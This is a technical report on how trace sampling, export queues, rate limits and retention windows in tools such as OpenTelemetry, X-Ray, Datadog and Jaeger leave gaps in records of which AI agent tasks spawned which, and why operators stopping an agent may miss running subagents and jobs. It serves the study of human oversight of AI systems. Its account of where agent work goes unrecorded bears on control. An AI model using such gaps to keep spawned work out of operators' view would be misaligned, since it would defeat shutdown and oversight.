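# Gaps that trace sampling and short retention leave in records of task lineage

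## What a trace records and what a shutdown needs to know

Distributed tracing follows one request through a system of many cooperating programs. Each program that handles the request records what it did, when it began and finished, and which other program asked for the work. A central store then combines these records into one trace. Engineers developed the technique to find out why a request was slow or failed, and it is still mainly a debugging tool.

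The notes also show which piece of work started which. This matters for AI agents, because an agent with a large task may start further agents (subagents) to do parts of it, and these may start jobs of their own. Stopping the first agent does not by itself stop the others, so anyone who wants to stop them all needs a list of them. Tracing data usually can't provide a complete list in time, because operators tend to keep only a sample of their traces and delete those after days or weeks, and the record of a task normally reaches them only once the task is over.

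### One request, step by step

The basic record is the span, which describes one operation. It holds the operation's start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that caused it. A trace is all the spans that share one trace identifier, normally those that one request caused. *Traces*, an introductory page from OpenTelemetry, the open-source project behind a widely used set of tracing libraries and specifications, gives an example with three spans. One, named "hello", is the root because it has no parent, and the other two have hello's identifier as their parent identifier.

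From here on, I use a larger example. A root AI task starts three subagents, A, B and C, and each subagent starts four jobs (A1 to A4, B1 to B4 and C1 to C4), for a total of 16 tasks. A descendant is any task that a given task started, directly or through other tasks, so the root has fifteen descendants and each subagent has four. For simplicity, each task produces exactly one span. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover subagents with an "invoke_agent" operation, which has one form for remote agents and another for agents running inside the same process, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026).

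Tracing libraries pass identifiers between services in an HTTP header named "traceparent", defined by the World Wide Web Consortium's *Trace Context* standard. The request that starts the root task arrives without this header, so the library creates a new trace identifier. It then applies its sampler, the rule that decides whether to record the task. According to OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification, the library generates a span identifier whatever the sampler decides. An unrecorded task therefore still has both identifiers and passes them on, but they never reach storage.

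When the root calls subagent A, the library adds the header to the call, with a version number, the trace identifier (32 hexadecimal digits), the identifier of the calling span (16 digits) and two digits of flags. As OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes, A's library reads the header and takes its trace identifier and parent identifier from it. When A starts job A1, the trace identifier stays the same and A's span identifier replaces the root's. So A1's span points to A, and only A's span points to the root. If A's span is missing, the shared trace identifier still places A1 in the right trace, but an operator can no longer see how A1 descends from the root.

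One bit of the header, the sampled flag, shows the next service whether the caller may have recorded the request. A value of 0 means that it did not, and a value of 1 means that it may have, though W3C notes that setting the flag does not guarantee a recorded trace. By default, OpenTelemetry's libraries record every root span, and each child follows its parent. Operators who want less data change the rule at the root, so that the library decides whether to record when the request begins. This is called head-based sampling. If the root is not recorded, none of its fifteen descendants are either. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this property coherence and defends it because a fragment of a trace has little diagnostic value. For someone trying to stop the tasks, coherence is a drawback, because an unsampled family leaves no recorded member that could lead to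 the others.

When a recorded span ends, the library places it in a queue in the program's memory. OpenTelemetry's batching processor, at its default settings, sends up to 512 spans at a time and waits at most five seconds between batches. The queue holds 2,048 spans, and the processor drops any that arrive while it is full. If an export still fails after any retries, the library must drop that batch too. The remaining spans go either straight to the tracing backend, which stores traces and answers queries about them, or first to a collector, a program that receives spans from many services, processes them and passes them on. The backend uses the trace identifier to join spans from different machines, and keeps the result for a fixed period called the retention window.

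### Tasks that are still running

The queue receives spans only after they end. OpenTelemetry's specification requires every standard library to include a simple processor and a batching processor, and both pass on finished spans. While a task runs, its span exists only in the memory of the process running it.

Suppose an operator decides to stop the sixteen tasks halfway through. Subagent A and its jobs have finished. B is still running, and two of its four jobs have finished. C and all its jobs are still running. No trace data has been lost to sampling or in the network.

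| Task | State | Span in the backend | Trace of it in another span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | running | no | A's span names it as parent |
| A, A1–A4 | finished | yes | – |
| B | running | no | B1 and B2 name it as parent |
| B1, B2 | finished | yes | – |
| B3, B4 | running | no | none |
| C, C1–C4 | running | no | none |

The backend holds seven spans, all from tasks that no longer need stopping. A careful operator can infer two more tasks, the root and B, from parent identifiers that match no stored span. The backend has no record of the other seven running tasks. It would hold the same seven spans if the root had never started C and B had started only two jobs.

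Some monitoring products send spans even later. According to Sentry's *Streamed Spans for Python (SDK v3.x)*, version 2 of the company's Python library by default collects all spans in memory and sends them together when the root span ends. If the sixteen tasks had run inside one Python process with that library, the backend would have no spans yet. Version 3, which Sentry has announced for November 2026, sends spans in batches as they finish, so the operator would see the seven finished tasks but none of the nine still running.

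Traces record queued work somewhat better. OpenTelemetry distinguishes a producer span, which covers the creation of a job, from a consumer span, which covers its processing and may start long after the producer span has ended. If C handed its jobs to a queue, the producer spans would end at the hand-off and soon reach the backend, so the operator would at least know that C had created four jobs. This is about as close as ordinary tracing comes to recording a task at its start. However, a program may put queued work in a trace of its own and tie it to the original trace with a link, which OpenTelemetry describes as optional. Without the link, a search by trace identifier will not find the job.

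A span stays out of the queue while it is running, and if its process dies first, the span never enters it. In *OpenTelemetry and timeouts*, a thread on a forum for the programming language Elixir, one user reports that when a client hangs up early, the system terminates the process handling the request, the current child span never ends, and only the root span arrives. The user found this especially annoying because the requests that time out were the ones worth examining. This is one user's report about a young library, but the behavior follows directly from how the specification works. An orderly exit gives the library a chance to send the finished spans in its queue, but an operator who kills a process outright destroys both the queue and the spans still open, and with them the evidence of what that process was doing.

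### Work on recording unfinished spans

OpenTelemetry's specification already has the hook that a fix would need. When a span starts, the library calls the OnStart method of each span processor, the component that handles spans inside the library. The specification suggests using this method to print information about all active spans at intervals. The built-in processors don't send anything at that point, so somebody has to write one that does. OnStart also runs only for spans that the library is recording. The AlwaysRecord sampler makes the library record spans that the sampling rule would have dropped, so processors receive them but exporters don't. With this sampler and a custom processor, a program could keep a local list of every task it has started, sampled or not.

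The proposal *Visibility Challenge*, on OpenTelemetry's discussion board, would build such a facility into the standard pipeline. Libraries would export incomplete spans at intervals to a new component, the partial trace connector. The connector would hold these spans, forward them with markers so that operators could see work in progress, and close them if the process died. The proposal leaves several questions open, including how often to export and which component should decide that a partial span is complete. The second is hard because, from outside, a process that has gone silent may have crashed or may only be busy. One participant asks how early exports would interact with the timeouts that collectors and backends apply. Another describes an experimental design that writes start, update and end events to memory shared between processes, so that a collector could still read them after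 the program had died.

Several partial solutions exist. G-Research, a quantitative finance firm, publishes an early extension (version 0.0.4) for partial spans in Microsoft's .NET framework. Other extensions write a log entry when a span starts, repeat it at a set interval while the span is active, and write a last one when the span ends. This approach fits the direction of OpenTelemetry as a whole, whose *Deprecating Span Events API* recommends that new code record events as logs correlated with the current span instead of attaching them to it. Logfire, a monitoring product from the software company Pydantic, sends "pending" spans before they end, but Pydantic limited them to its own exporters in 2024, according to its *Release Notes*. A customer who also sent traces to another backend would not have found the pending spans there.

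None of this is standard behaviour yet, so an operator who has not installed something like it should assume that the backend contains records of finished work only.

### Dapper and the needs of debugging

Modern tracing practice comes largely from Google. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described a system that Google had already run in production for more than two years. The paper's figures are dated, but its reasoning still applies. Google built Dapper to give its developers more information about complex systems, in which a single web search might involve thousands of machines and no engineer knew every service on the path. Dapper already had spans, parent identifiers and a shared trace identifier, in much the form that OpenTelemetry uses.

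Dapper, Google's tracing system, sampled requests to limit overhead. When Sigelman and colleagues traced every request on a web search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3%. At one request in 1,024, any slowdown was within experimental error, and the first production version used that rate throughout Google. Even with sampling, Google's clusters produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day. Users wanted traces kept for at least two weeks, and the team added a second round of sampling during collection to limit storage and write traffic.

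Sigelman and colleagues did not think developers lost much by sampling, at least for busy services, because an important pattern that turned up once would turn up thousands of times. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* currently gives similar advice. If most requests succeed without trouble, it says, "you don't always need a ton of data", only a suitable sample. This is sound for debugging, because a developer who wants to know why searches are slow needs to look at only a few slow searches, and it doesn't matter which ones.

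The argument depends on repetition, however. Sigelman and colleagues noted that services with little traffic could miss important events at a sampling rate of one in 1,024. Such services could also tolerate tracing every request, so the team moved towards a scheme that adjusts the rate to the load. They gave dozens of requests per second as an example of low volume. Many systems that start AI subagents probably have similarly low volume, so the latency measured on Google's search cluster is a weak reason for sampling them.

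### Missing records and missing tasks

A shutdown requires identifying every job that is still running, so traces of typical jobs are not enough. If job C4 is still running, neither a good trace of C3 nor a thousand traces of similar jobs from last week will help to stop it. If C4 can also start further tasks, stopping the other fifteen jobs accomplishes little.

Let D be the set of descendants still able to run at the moment of the shutdown, including those waiting in a queue, for a timer or for a retry. Let L be the list of tasks that the operator can draw from the stored data. For the shutdown to reach every descendant that could still run, every member of D must be in L. If L also contains a finished task such as A1, the operator only sends one unnecessary stop order. A debugging tool can work with a tiny fraction of D, or none of it, because a finished task is often more useful to examine.

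The operator also has to know that containment holds, so "no record found" must mean "no such task". In an ordinary tracing backend, it can also mean that the task is still running and its span has not ended, the process crashed, a full queue dropped the span, the sampler rejected the whole trace, or the backend deleted the trace when its retention window closed. A query returns the same empty answer in all of these cases. If the operator sees fifteen tasks and a warning that one is missing, they can look for it or cut off the machines where it might be running, but without the warning they will reasonably stop at those fifteen.

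A lineage record is any stored data that shows which task started which. It is shutdown-grade if an operator can use it to list every descendant still able to run, and can tell when the list is incomplete. The trace of the sixteen tasks meets neither condition, even with perfect sampling. Exporting spans at their start would fix only part of the problem, because the sampler may reject a start record or the backend may delete it while the task is still alive. Gaps also arise when programs lack tracing libraries, or when a call loses the header and the callee begins an unrelated trace. This report focuses on sampling and retention, which leave gaps even when every program is instrumented correctly and every call carries its header.

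## Head-based sampling and rate limits

With head-based sampling, one decision at the root normally determines whether an operator can later find any of the sixteen tasks in the family. Rate limits and full export queues cause further losses, and both kinds increase when many tasks start at once.

### The decision at the root

Under the method in OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, the library reads the last 14 digits of the trace identifier as a number, R, which can take 2⁵⁶ equally likely values. The operator chooses a sampling probability p, and the library converts it into a threshold:

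T = (1 − p) × 2⁵⁶

The library records the span if R is at least T. At a 100% sampling rate, T is zero and every span passes. At 1%, T is about 71.3 quadrillion and R can go up to about 72.1 quadrillion, so only the top hundredth of identifiers pass. In hexadecimal, this threshold starts with fd70a4. Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* compares it with a random value starting with fe1234, which is larger, so the library records that trace.

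Repeating the comparison for the same identifier always gives the same answer. This helps a little when a query returns nothing, because an operator who finds a trace identifier elsewhere, such as in a log line, can calculate whether the sampler rejected that trace. The operator cannot calculate which tasks the trace contained.

The library normally makes this comparison once per request, at the root. OpenTelemetry's default sampler, ParentBased(root=AlwaysOn), combines a rule for root spans with the parent-based rule for the rest. Operators who want only 1% of traces keep the parent-based rule and put a ratio sampler at the root. *Sampling Strategies*, from the documentation of the search and analytics project OpenSearch, advises keeping all traces below 100 requests per second and 10% between 100 and 1,000. Above that it suggests 5%, with a second selection after the traces are complete.

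With parent-based sampling at 1%, 99% of task families leave no spans, and the other 1% leave all sixteen once their tasks have finished. The backend therefore has a 1% chance of ever holding a record of a particular family that an operator needs to stop.

Operators can exempt some kinds of work from sampling. OpenTelemetry's specification gives an example configuration, still marked as in development, that never records health checks, always records checkouts and records 10% of everything else. An operator could put agent tasks in the "always" group, but the rule has to apply where the trace starts. AWS's *Configuring sampling rules*, in the guide to its X-Ray tracing service, describes a common mistake in which a team writes a strict rule for service B, which service A always calls, and the rule never takes effect because B follows A's decision. This mistake is easy to make with agents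 because a user's click usually reaches a web front end first. If the front end records 1% of its requests, the agent service will receive a sampled flag of 0 for the other 99% and ignore its own rule.

OpenTelemetry's sampler has an optional setting for what a service does when a remote caller has not recorded the request. If the agent service uses it to record all such requests, it sends a flag of 1 to its subagents, and they and their jobs record their work too. The front end's span is still missing, but an operator doesn't need it to stop the agents.

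### Services that decide for themselves

A single rate for the whole system is awkward when services handle very different volumes. In an OpenTelemetry example, a front end records every request, a storage service records one in ten and a busy cache records one in a thousand. Each service's owners want to set their own limit and still get some complete traces. They can do both if every service compares the same random value R with its own threshold. Any trace that passes at 0.1% also passes at 10%, so services with higher rates record every trace the cache records. OpenTelemetry calls this consistent probability sampling.

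Suppose the root task records at 100%, the subagents at 10% and the jobs at 1%. With one shared R, there are three possible outcomes:

| Where R falls | Probability | Tasks recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 90% of values | 90% | Root |
| Next 9% | 9% | Root, A, B, C |
| Top 1% | 1% | All sixteen |

*Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021) shows that when services share one random number, the chance of a complete trace equals the smallest sampling rate in it. If each service drew its own number, the rates would multiply. The path from the root through A to A1 would then have a 100% × 10% × 1%, or 0.1%, chance of being complete, compared with 1% for a shared number. All sixteen tasks would be recorded together in about one in 10²⁷ families.

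The middle row of the table is the most misleading for a shutdown. The operator sees a root with three properly connected subagents and no sign that twelve jobs exist. Ertl, a researcher at the monitoring company Dynatrace, points out that when only the last tasks in a tree are missing, the gap often can't be detected from the data. Recorded spans carry their own sampling rates, but services don't report the rates of spans they discard. He suggests storing the number of children with each span if completeness matters. If subagent A had a recorded count of four but no recorded jobs, the operator could tell that the trace was incomplete. However, the count is final only when A finishes, and it is lost if A's span is missing.

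For years, OpenTelemetry's ratio sampler did not guarantee that different libraries would keep the same traces. The first stable specification left the algorithm as a "TODO" because the working group could not agree on which bits of a trace identifier were random, so libraries in different languages, or even two versions of one library, could choose a different 10% of the same traces. OpenTelemetry told users to apply the sampler only at the root, with the parent-based rule below it. A newer draft of W3C's standard adds a flag that marks the last 56 bits of an identifier as random, and OpenTelemetry has built the sampler's replacement, ProbabilitySampler, on that. The replacement has "Development" status, and library maintainers may not change the old sampler's behaviour before January 1, 2027. Until every library in a system has been upgraded, OpenTelemetry's advice to sample only at the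 root still applies.

Sampling decisions are also independent when each job starts its own trace. According to AWS, its sampling rules apply again when a background worker begins a new trace. If the twelve jobs in the example run this way and each has a 10% chance of being sampled, the backend will record 1.2 of them on average, with about a 28% chance of recording none and a 10⁻¹² chance of recording all twelve. One shared decision at 10% gives the same average, but the backend records all twelve jobs 10% of the time and none the other 90%.

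For a shutdown, the scattered records left by independent sampling decisions can be more useful than an occasional whole trace, because at least one job is visible 72% of the time and its record may link to the task that created it. OpenTelemetry can also coordinate sampling across separate traces. If a program copies an explicit random value into each new trace, services with the same sampling rate will keep or drop the whole group together.

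A child can also have a higher sampling rate than its parent. Dapper allowed this so that rarely used branches would show up more often. The backend may then hold job A1 without its parent A. Ertl proposes repairing such breaks by having each service that does not record its own span pass on the identifier of the nearest recorded ancestor and the number of generations skipped. The operator could then see that A1 is two steps below the root even though A's span is missing. This reconnects recorded tasks but recovers nothing about a branch in which no service recorded anything.

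### Rate limits

A percentage does not cap the amount of data. If traffic grows tenfold, so does the number of traces at 1%. Operators and vendors therefore also set limits in traces per second. Ertl gives a simple way to do it, in which the sampling rate depends on the average time between recent spans, ΔT, and the limit, f:

rate = min(1, ΔT × f)

With a limit of ten per second and one arrival per second, the formula gives 10, which the minimum reduces to 1, so the library records everything. At 1,000 arrivals per second, ΔT is a thousandth of a second and the rate drops to 1%. The limit is meant to reduce the share of tasks recorded as the number of tasks rises.

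Default sampling rates differ widely among commercial and open-source tracing tools. By default, AWS's X-Ray library records the first request each second and 5% of the rest. According to *Ingestion Mechanisms*, by the monitoring company Datadog, the Datadog Agent (a program that runs alongside the services and forwards their spans) adjusts sampling rates by default to aim for ten traces per second. If the customer sets percentages by rule instead, each running copy of a service may keep up to 100 traces per second. Jaeger, an open-source tracing backend, can send sampling settings to the libraries that report to it. If nobody has configured these settings, it sends a rate of 0.1%.

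The table applies these defaults to tasks that each start their own trace in one copy of one service. The last column assumes that 1,000 such tasks start within one second.

| System | Default | One new task per second | 1,000 new tasks in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry library | Record everything | All recorded | All, if the export queue copes |
| AWS X-Ray library | First each second, then 5% | All recorded | About 51 |
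| Datadog, automatic rates | Aim for 10 per second | All or nearly all recorded | About 10 once the rates adjust |
| Datadog, rule set to 100% | At most 100 per second | All recorded | 100 |
| Jaeger, nothing configured | 0.1% | One in 1,000 recorded | About 1 |

On a quiet day, an operator using X-Ray or Datadog would see every task and could reasonably conclude that the system records them all. The gap would appear when an agent starts launching hundreds of tasks. Datadog's 100% rule is the most misleading setting in the table, because the operator has chosen to record every trace.

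These limits count traces. If all 1,000 tasks belong to one request and pass its header along, they share one sampling decision and count once toward the limit, so the whole trace may be kept. The table applies when descendant tasks lose their connection to the request, for instance because they are scheduled jobs or because an agent launched them through a tool that does not forward the header.

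Where a limit applies also affects how many requests are recorded. If X-Ray's rules are in a file inside each copy of a service, every copy records its own first request each second, so ten busy copies record at least ten requests per second in total. If the operator manages the rules centrally, the copies share one allowance. According to AWS, a copy that has not yet received its share may borrow one trace per second.

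Automatic sampling rates lag behind changes in traffic. Datadog notes that its target fluctuates with traffic spikes, and Ertl explains that in head-based sampling generally, when a service far down the chain is overloaded, the correction has to travel back to the root. At the start of a burst the old, higher rate still applies, so a system may record more tasks than its target. After the burst, the low rate may linger, and tasks that start then are less likely to be recorded than the traffic would justify.

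The Agent has two samplers that can keep traces Datadog's automatic rates reject. One keeps up to ten traces per second that contain errors. The other, which is off by default, keeps up to five traces per second of rare kinds. Both work on the spans from one host, so they may keep only part of a request that crosses several hosts. A runaway family whose tasks all succeed will not trigger the error sampler.

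An operator can at least find out that a limit has been active. Datadog's console estimates the share of a service's traces that the limiter dropped. According to Datadog's *Ingestion Controls*, a warning icon appears once that share reaches 25%. The console also shows smaller losses, without the icon. The operator cannot identify the missing tasks from this share.

### Full queues and failed batches

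Sampling rules and root-level rate limits drop whole traces. Individual spans can also be lost during export, leaving a trace incomplete. OpenTelemetry's batching processor queues up to 2,048 spans and sends them in batches of up to 512, one batch at a time. Each attempt can last 30 seconds before the library cancels it.

If the collector stops responding, the queue has to hold every span that ends during those 30 seconds, and it has room for about 68 per second. Many services stay below that rate and lose at most the batch in transit during a short outage. A burst can cause much larger losses. If one process finishes 10,000 short jobs during a single export, the library can hold at most 2,560 of their spans, with 512 in the batch and 2,048 in the queue, and it drops at least 7,440. Only sampled spans take up room in the queue, so raising the sampling rate to 100% to get a full record also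 makes overflow more likely.

Even a very small loss rate can leave many large families incomplete. If each span has an independent probability q of being lost, a family of n spans is complete with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At a loss rate of 0.1%, a family of 16 spans is complete 98.4% of the time, a family of 693 about 50%, and a family of 1,200 about 30%. For the family of 1,200 to be complete 99% of the time, the loss rate would have to fall to about one span in 120,000.

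Spans tend to be lost in clumps, because a failed export loses a whole batch. Suppose the average loss is still 0.1%, but the library loses spans only in whole batches. A family of 1,200 spans from one process fits into three batches and is complete about 99.7% of the time, but each lost batch removes up to 512 tasks. The independent formula works better when the tasks run on many machines that each send their own batches.

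The effect of losing a span also depends on whether its task has children. If subagent A's span is lost, an operator can still infer A from its four jobs, but if C4's span is lost, no other span refers to C4. Twelve of the sixteen tasks are jobs with no children, so three out of four single losses leave no sign of the missing task. The share is higher in families where each agent starts more jobs.

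Datadog and AWS acknowledge that their tracing tools can lose data. A Datadog Agent that runs out of processor time or memory may drop spans and leave traces incomplete. AWS tells X-Ray customers that they can raise the sampling rate, but that doing so does not guarantee the capture of every trace. In its best-practice guide, AWS advises against sampling at 100%, partly because customers might then expect X-Ray never to lose a trace. By default, the X-Ray library sends data by UDP, a network protocol that does not confirm delivery. On its Chinese site, AWS tells customers not to use X-Ray for audit or compliance because it does not guarantee complete data.

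### Estimating totals

Head-based sampling suits the work that tracing was built for. The decision takes one comparison, and no service has to hold spans in memory while it waits for the rest of a trace. OpenTelemetry describes the method as a blunt instrument, because it cannot guarantee that traces with errors are kept, but also as easy to configure and efficient. The random choice ignores what a request does, so slow requests make up about the same share of the sample as of real traffic.

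Sampling doesn't have to distort counts either. If a backend receives 10% of the traces and simply counts them, its charts will show a tenth of the real traffic. OpenTelemetry's newer method stores the sampling threshold with each recorded trace, so the backend can work out the probability and weight the trace accordingly. At 1%, each recorded span stands for about 100. Elastic's engineers added this method to the Java, JavaScript and Python libraries, which previously had no ready-made implementation of the specification.

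Ertl extends the idea to traces in which services use different rates. To estimate how many spans there were, the backend adds up 1/r over all recorded spans, where r is the sampling rate of each. In the example with rates of 100%, 10% and 1%, the recorded root counts as 1, each recorded subagent as 10 and each recorded job as 100. There are three possible estimates for the family of sixteen:

| Tasks recorded | Probability | Estimated number of tasks |
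|---|---|---|
| Root | 90% | 1 |
| Root, A, B, C | 9% | 31 |
| All sixteen | 1% | 1,231 |

The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 31 + 0.01 × 1,231 = 16, so the estimator is unbiased, but it is wrong for every individual family. Over a million such families, the errors largely cancel, and the estimated total of 16 million would typically be off by less than 1%.

For other quantities Ertl has a general formula. Let Y be the recorded spans of a trace and q(Y) the quantity of interest, calculated as if Y were the whole trace. Let v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ be the different sampling rates found in Y, and let Yⱼ be the recorded spans with rates above vⱼ. The estimate is:

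Q = q(Y)/v₁ − Σ q(Yⱼ) × (1/vⱼ − 1/vⱼ₊₁), summed over j from 1 to n − 1

The first term weights the quantity as if only the most complete outcome counted. The sum subtracts what the less complete outcomes already contribute to the average. When all sixteen tasks are on record, the count of spans gives 1,600 − 360 − 9, or 1,231, as in the table. The formula can be used without knowing whether the trace is complete. For quantities that can only grow as more spans are recorded, such as the number of tasks, its error is no larger than that of an estimate from complete traces alone. In the example, the standard deviation for one family is about 122 tasks, compared with 159 when the backend uses only complete traces.

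That guarantee does not cover questions about absence, which are the ones a shutdown raises. Ertl's example is the number of traces that called service A but not service B. A recorded fragment that contains only A looks like such a trace, even if the call to B took place and went unrecorded. In the agent example, an operator might ask how many subagents started no jobs, and the true answer is zero. The formula gives zero when the backend has only the root, 30 when it has the root and the three subagents, and −270 when it has all sixteen tasks. The average is 0.09 × 30 − 0.01 × 270 = 0, so the method is still unbiased, but estimates of 30 and −270 are useless to someone deciding whether agent A has anything left to stop.

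Some systems count traces before sampling, so they do not need to estimate. Datadog calculates its performance metrics from all traces, including those its ingestion limits later discard, and OpenSearch advises users of its service maps to send every trace through the mapping step before any sampling. Such counts could be used to check a list of tasks. If the metrics show sixteen starts and the backend holds fifteen, one is missing. But standard metrics group counts by service and time period, so during a busy minute the operator could not tell which family the missing task belongs to. The check would need a count for each family, which the usual dashboards do not keep.

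## Tail-based sampling

Tail-based sampling delays the decision to keep a trace so that it can depend on what the request did. The libraries record every span and send them all to a collector, which holds each trace for a while and then keeps or drops it according to its contents. In 2022, OpenTelemetry described this as deciding after all the spans of a request have finished. Its current sampling documentation uses the more cautious phrase "all or most of the spans". If a task runs for hours, the collector is likely to decide before most of its spans have arrived.

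### From arrival to decision

The OpenTelemetry Collector provides a tail sampling processor. The processor needs all spans of a trace in the same collector, so large systems run two layers of collectors. The first layer uses a hash of each span's trace identifier to choose which second-layer collector receives the span. According to OpenTelemetry's *Load Balancing Exporter*, this routing does not depend on how busy each collector is. Spans from the sixteen tasks therefore go to the same collector whichever machines the tasks run on.

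When the first span of a trace arrives, the second-layer collector starts a timer and holds the trace's spans in memory. In OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the default wait is 30 seconds and the default limit is 50,000 traces. At the end of the wait, the processor tests the spans it has received against the operator's policies. A policy may match traces by error status, long duration or a particular attribute, or select them at random. If a drop policy matches, the processor discards the trace regardless of the other policies. Otherwise, it sends the trace to the backend if at least one keep policy matches and discards it if none do.

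After the decision, the processor frees most of the memory but keeps the decision until newer traces push it out. A late span gets the same decision if it is still stored, and an error in a late span doesn't reverse an earlier rejection. If the decision has gone, the processor treats the late span as the start of a new trace, waits another 30 seconds and decides again. Operators can add two caches that hold only trace identifiers and their decisions for longer. Both are off by default, and Grafana Labs' *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, which documents a wrapper around a newer version of the processor, lists the same defaults.

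The time that a decision stays available depends on traffic:

time = trace limit ÷ new traces per second

At the default limit and 100 new traces per second, that is 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes.

### What the usual policies keep

In *Control trace volume with OpenTelemetry tail-based sampling*, Meyer and Cai build a typical set of policies for Datadog's customers and test it on a simulated ride-hailing application. Their collector keeps every trace with an error and every trace that takes at least 750 milliseconds. It keeps 5% of the rest, but only 1% for the two busiest services, and drops successful health checks, which are requests that only check whether a service is up.

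Out of 1.87 million traces, the collector kept about 27,000, or 1.4%. It kept 48.5% of these because they were slow and 17.9% because they had errors. The random policies supplied the other third. Based on these shares, a fast trace without errors had about a one in 200 chance of being kept, which is lower than either of the random rates in the rules. Meyer and Cai do not explain the difference.

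Developers lose little through tail-based sampling. Meyer and Cai write that the error and latency policies alone remove 80–90% of the noise "with no risk of dropping important traces", by which they mean traces important for debugging. During a shutdown, the valuable record may be of a job that queued work or scheduled a task. Such a job often finishes in milliseconds and reports success, while the work it started may run for days. Because the processor keeps or drops whole traces, the record of the hand-off survives if another span in the trace is slow or has an error and arrives in time for the sampling decision. Otherwise, it survives only if the trace is among the small share kept at random.

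A 750-millisecond latency threshold would keep the traces of many agent tasks, since one call to a language model can easily take longer. But the threshold comes from requests that a user is waiting for. If nearly every agent trace exceeds it, the policy no longer reduces storage much, and the operator has a reason to raise the threshold.

Newer samplers adjust their rates automatically. Honeycomb's *Bringing the Most Advanced Sampling to the OpenTelemetry Collector* describes one that the monitoring company is donating to OpenTelemetry. It groups similar traces, for instance by service name and web address, and keeps a smaller share of the traces in busy groups than in quiet ones. By default, it recalculates the rates every 15 seconds. This helps preserve traces of rare requests, such as those from an agent that runs twice a day. But if a runaway agent starts thousands of near-identical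 jobs, each in its own trace, they form a busy group, and the sampler thins them out much as a rate limit would.

### A six-hour task and a thirty-second wait

Suppose the root task runs for six hours. It starts subagent A immediately, B after two hours and C after four. Each subagent runs for five minutes and starts a job after one, two, three and four minutes. Each job takes half a second and succeeds. The operator keeps traces with errors, traces of at least 750 milliseconds and a random 5%, using the default wait and trace limit.

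Libraries export a span only when it ends, so the first span to arrive is A1's, about one minute in. Thirty seconds later, the processor decides whether to keep the trace based on that one successful half-second span. Thirteen of the root's fifteen descendants do not exist yet. Only the random policy can keep the trace, and it does so for 5% of families.

What happens to the other fifteen spans then depends on how many unrelated traces pass through the same collector. The table covers the 95% of families that the random policy rejects.

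| New traces per second | Time before newer traces push a decision out | Spans that reach the backend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 14 hours | None |
| 100 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | Root |
| 1,000 | 50 seconds | Root, A, B, C |
| 2,000 | 25 seconds, less than the wait | None |

On the quiet collector, the processor still has the first decision six hours later, so it applies that decision to every late span and discards the whole family. At 100 new traces per second, the first decision still applies to A and its jobs, but the processor has no record of the trace by the time B starts, so it makes a new decision on B1's span. The random policy uses the trace identifier, so it gives the same result as before and the span is discarded. The same thing happens to C1. The root's span then arrives by itself and passes the latency test because it lasted six hours. The backend ends up with only the root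 span and no sign that the root started anything.

At 1,000 new traces per second, the processor loses each decision within a minute. Each subagent's five-minute span now arrives after the decision on its last job is lost, and the processor keeps the span because it is slow. The operator sees a neat tree of four tasks with no jobs. At 2,000 per second, the collector runs out of room before the 30 seconds are up and discards traces without testing them, including those with errors.

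Caching decisions to drop traces would make the second and third rows more consistent, but only by discarding the root and the subagents as well. Caching decisions to keep traces would help the 5% kept by chance, because their late spans would stay with the rest of the trace even if the policies changed in the meantime.

Some samplers wait for the root span, which seems a better signal that a trace is complete. Honeycomb's sampler decides two seconds after the root span arrives, or after 30 seconds if it hasn't arrived. OpenTelemetry's processor has a similar option. In a six-hour task, the root span arrives last, so the 30-second timeout still triggers the decision.

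Late spans can also lead the backend to report wrong durations. Grafana Labs' *Long-running traces* explains that Tempo, the company's tracing backend, may store spans that arrive far apart in different blocks, and a search may then report a duration based on only some of those blocks. Looking up the trace by its identifier is more accurate because it searches all matching blocks.

### Memory for a longer wait

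The obvious fix is to wait until the task is over. The memory this needs is roughly:

memory = spans per second × bytes per span × wait in seconds

At 100,000 spans per second and 1 KB per span, a 30-second wait requires holding 3 GB of spans, and a six-hour wait requires 2.16 TB. The trace limit also has to grow. If each trace had 16 spans, 6,250 new traces would arrive every second, and a single collector with the default limit would start evicting traces after eight seconds. A six-hour wait would require room for 135 million traces.

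One kilobyte is probably too low for a span held in memory. Meyer and Cai's sizing guide gives about 1.5 GB for 10,000 spans per second. With the 30-second wait in the accompanying configuration, that is 5 KB per span. A benchmark by Elastic suggests a similar figure. Its collector received about 258,000 spans, mostly over ten minutes, and held them for five minutes, and its program memory peaked at 699 MiB. At 5 KB per span, the six-hour buffer would need about 11 TB.

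Disk is much cheaper than memory, and Elastic has contributed an option to keep the buffer on disk. Elastic tested it together with another new option, which checks spans as they arrive and exports a trace as soon as it meets a policy for keeping it. Peak program memory fell by 65% and CPU use rose by about 90%, and the processor exported the same 2,477 spans with and without the two options. The test ran at a few hundred spans per second, far below 100,000, and Elastic says both features are at an early stage. The component listing for OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* still has disk storage behind an alpha-stage switch.

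A longer wait has another drawback that matters more in a shutdown. In the processor's default mode, no part of a trace reaches the backend until the wait ends. With a six-hour wait, an operator who wants to stop the family after three hours finds no spans there, even though A and its jobs finished long ago. A short wait sends records to the backend sooner but splits the family into pieces, and the policies may reject most of them.

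### Split and evicted traces

The calculation so far assumes that the trace stays on one collector. OpenTelemetry estimates that when operators add or remove collectors, about 1/N of the trace identifiers move to a different one, where N is the number of collectors. The new collector has neither the earlier spans nor the earlier decision. With ten collectors, if the number changes every half hour for six hours and each change moves a random tenth of traces, a family has a 0.9¹², or 28%, chance of staying on one collector.

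Such moves hardly matter for requests that last a second. OpenTelemetry calls the routing "stable enough for most cases" and suggests that operators whose list of collectors changes constantly group each trace's spans before routing them. Grouping also requires buffering spans and waiting, so it doesn't help with a six-hour trace.

First-layer collectors also detect changes at slightly different times. By default, a collector that finds the others through DNS checks for changes every five seconds. Until the next check, it may send spans to a machine that is gone. The exporter retries a failed delivery to the same address, but it does not send the data to a healthy collector instead unless the operator turns on a further layer of retries.

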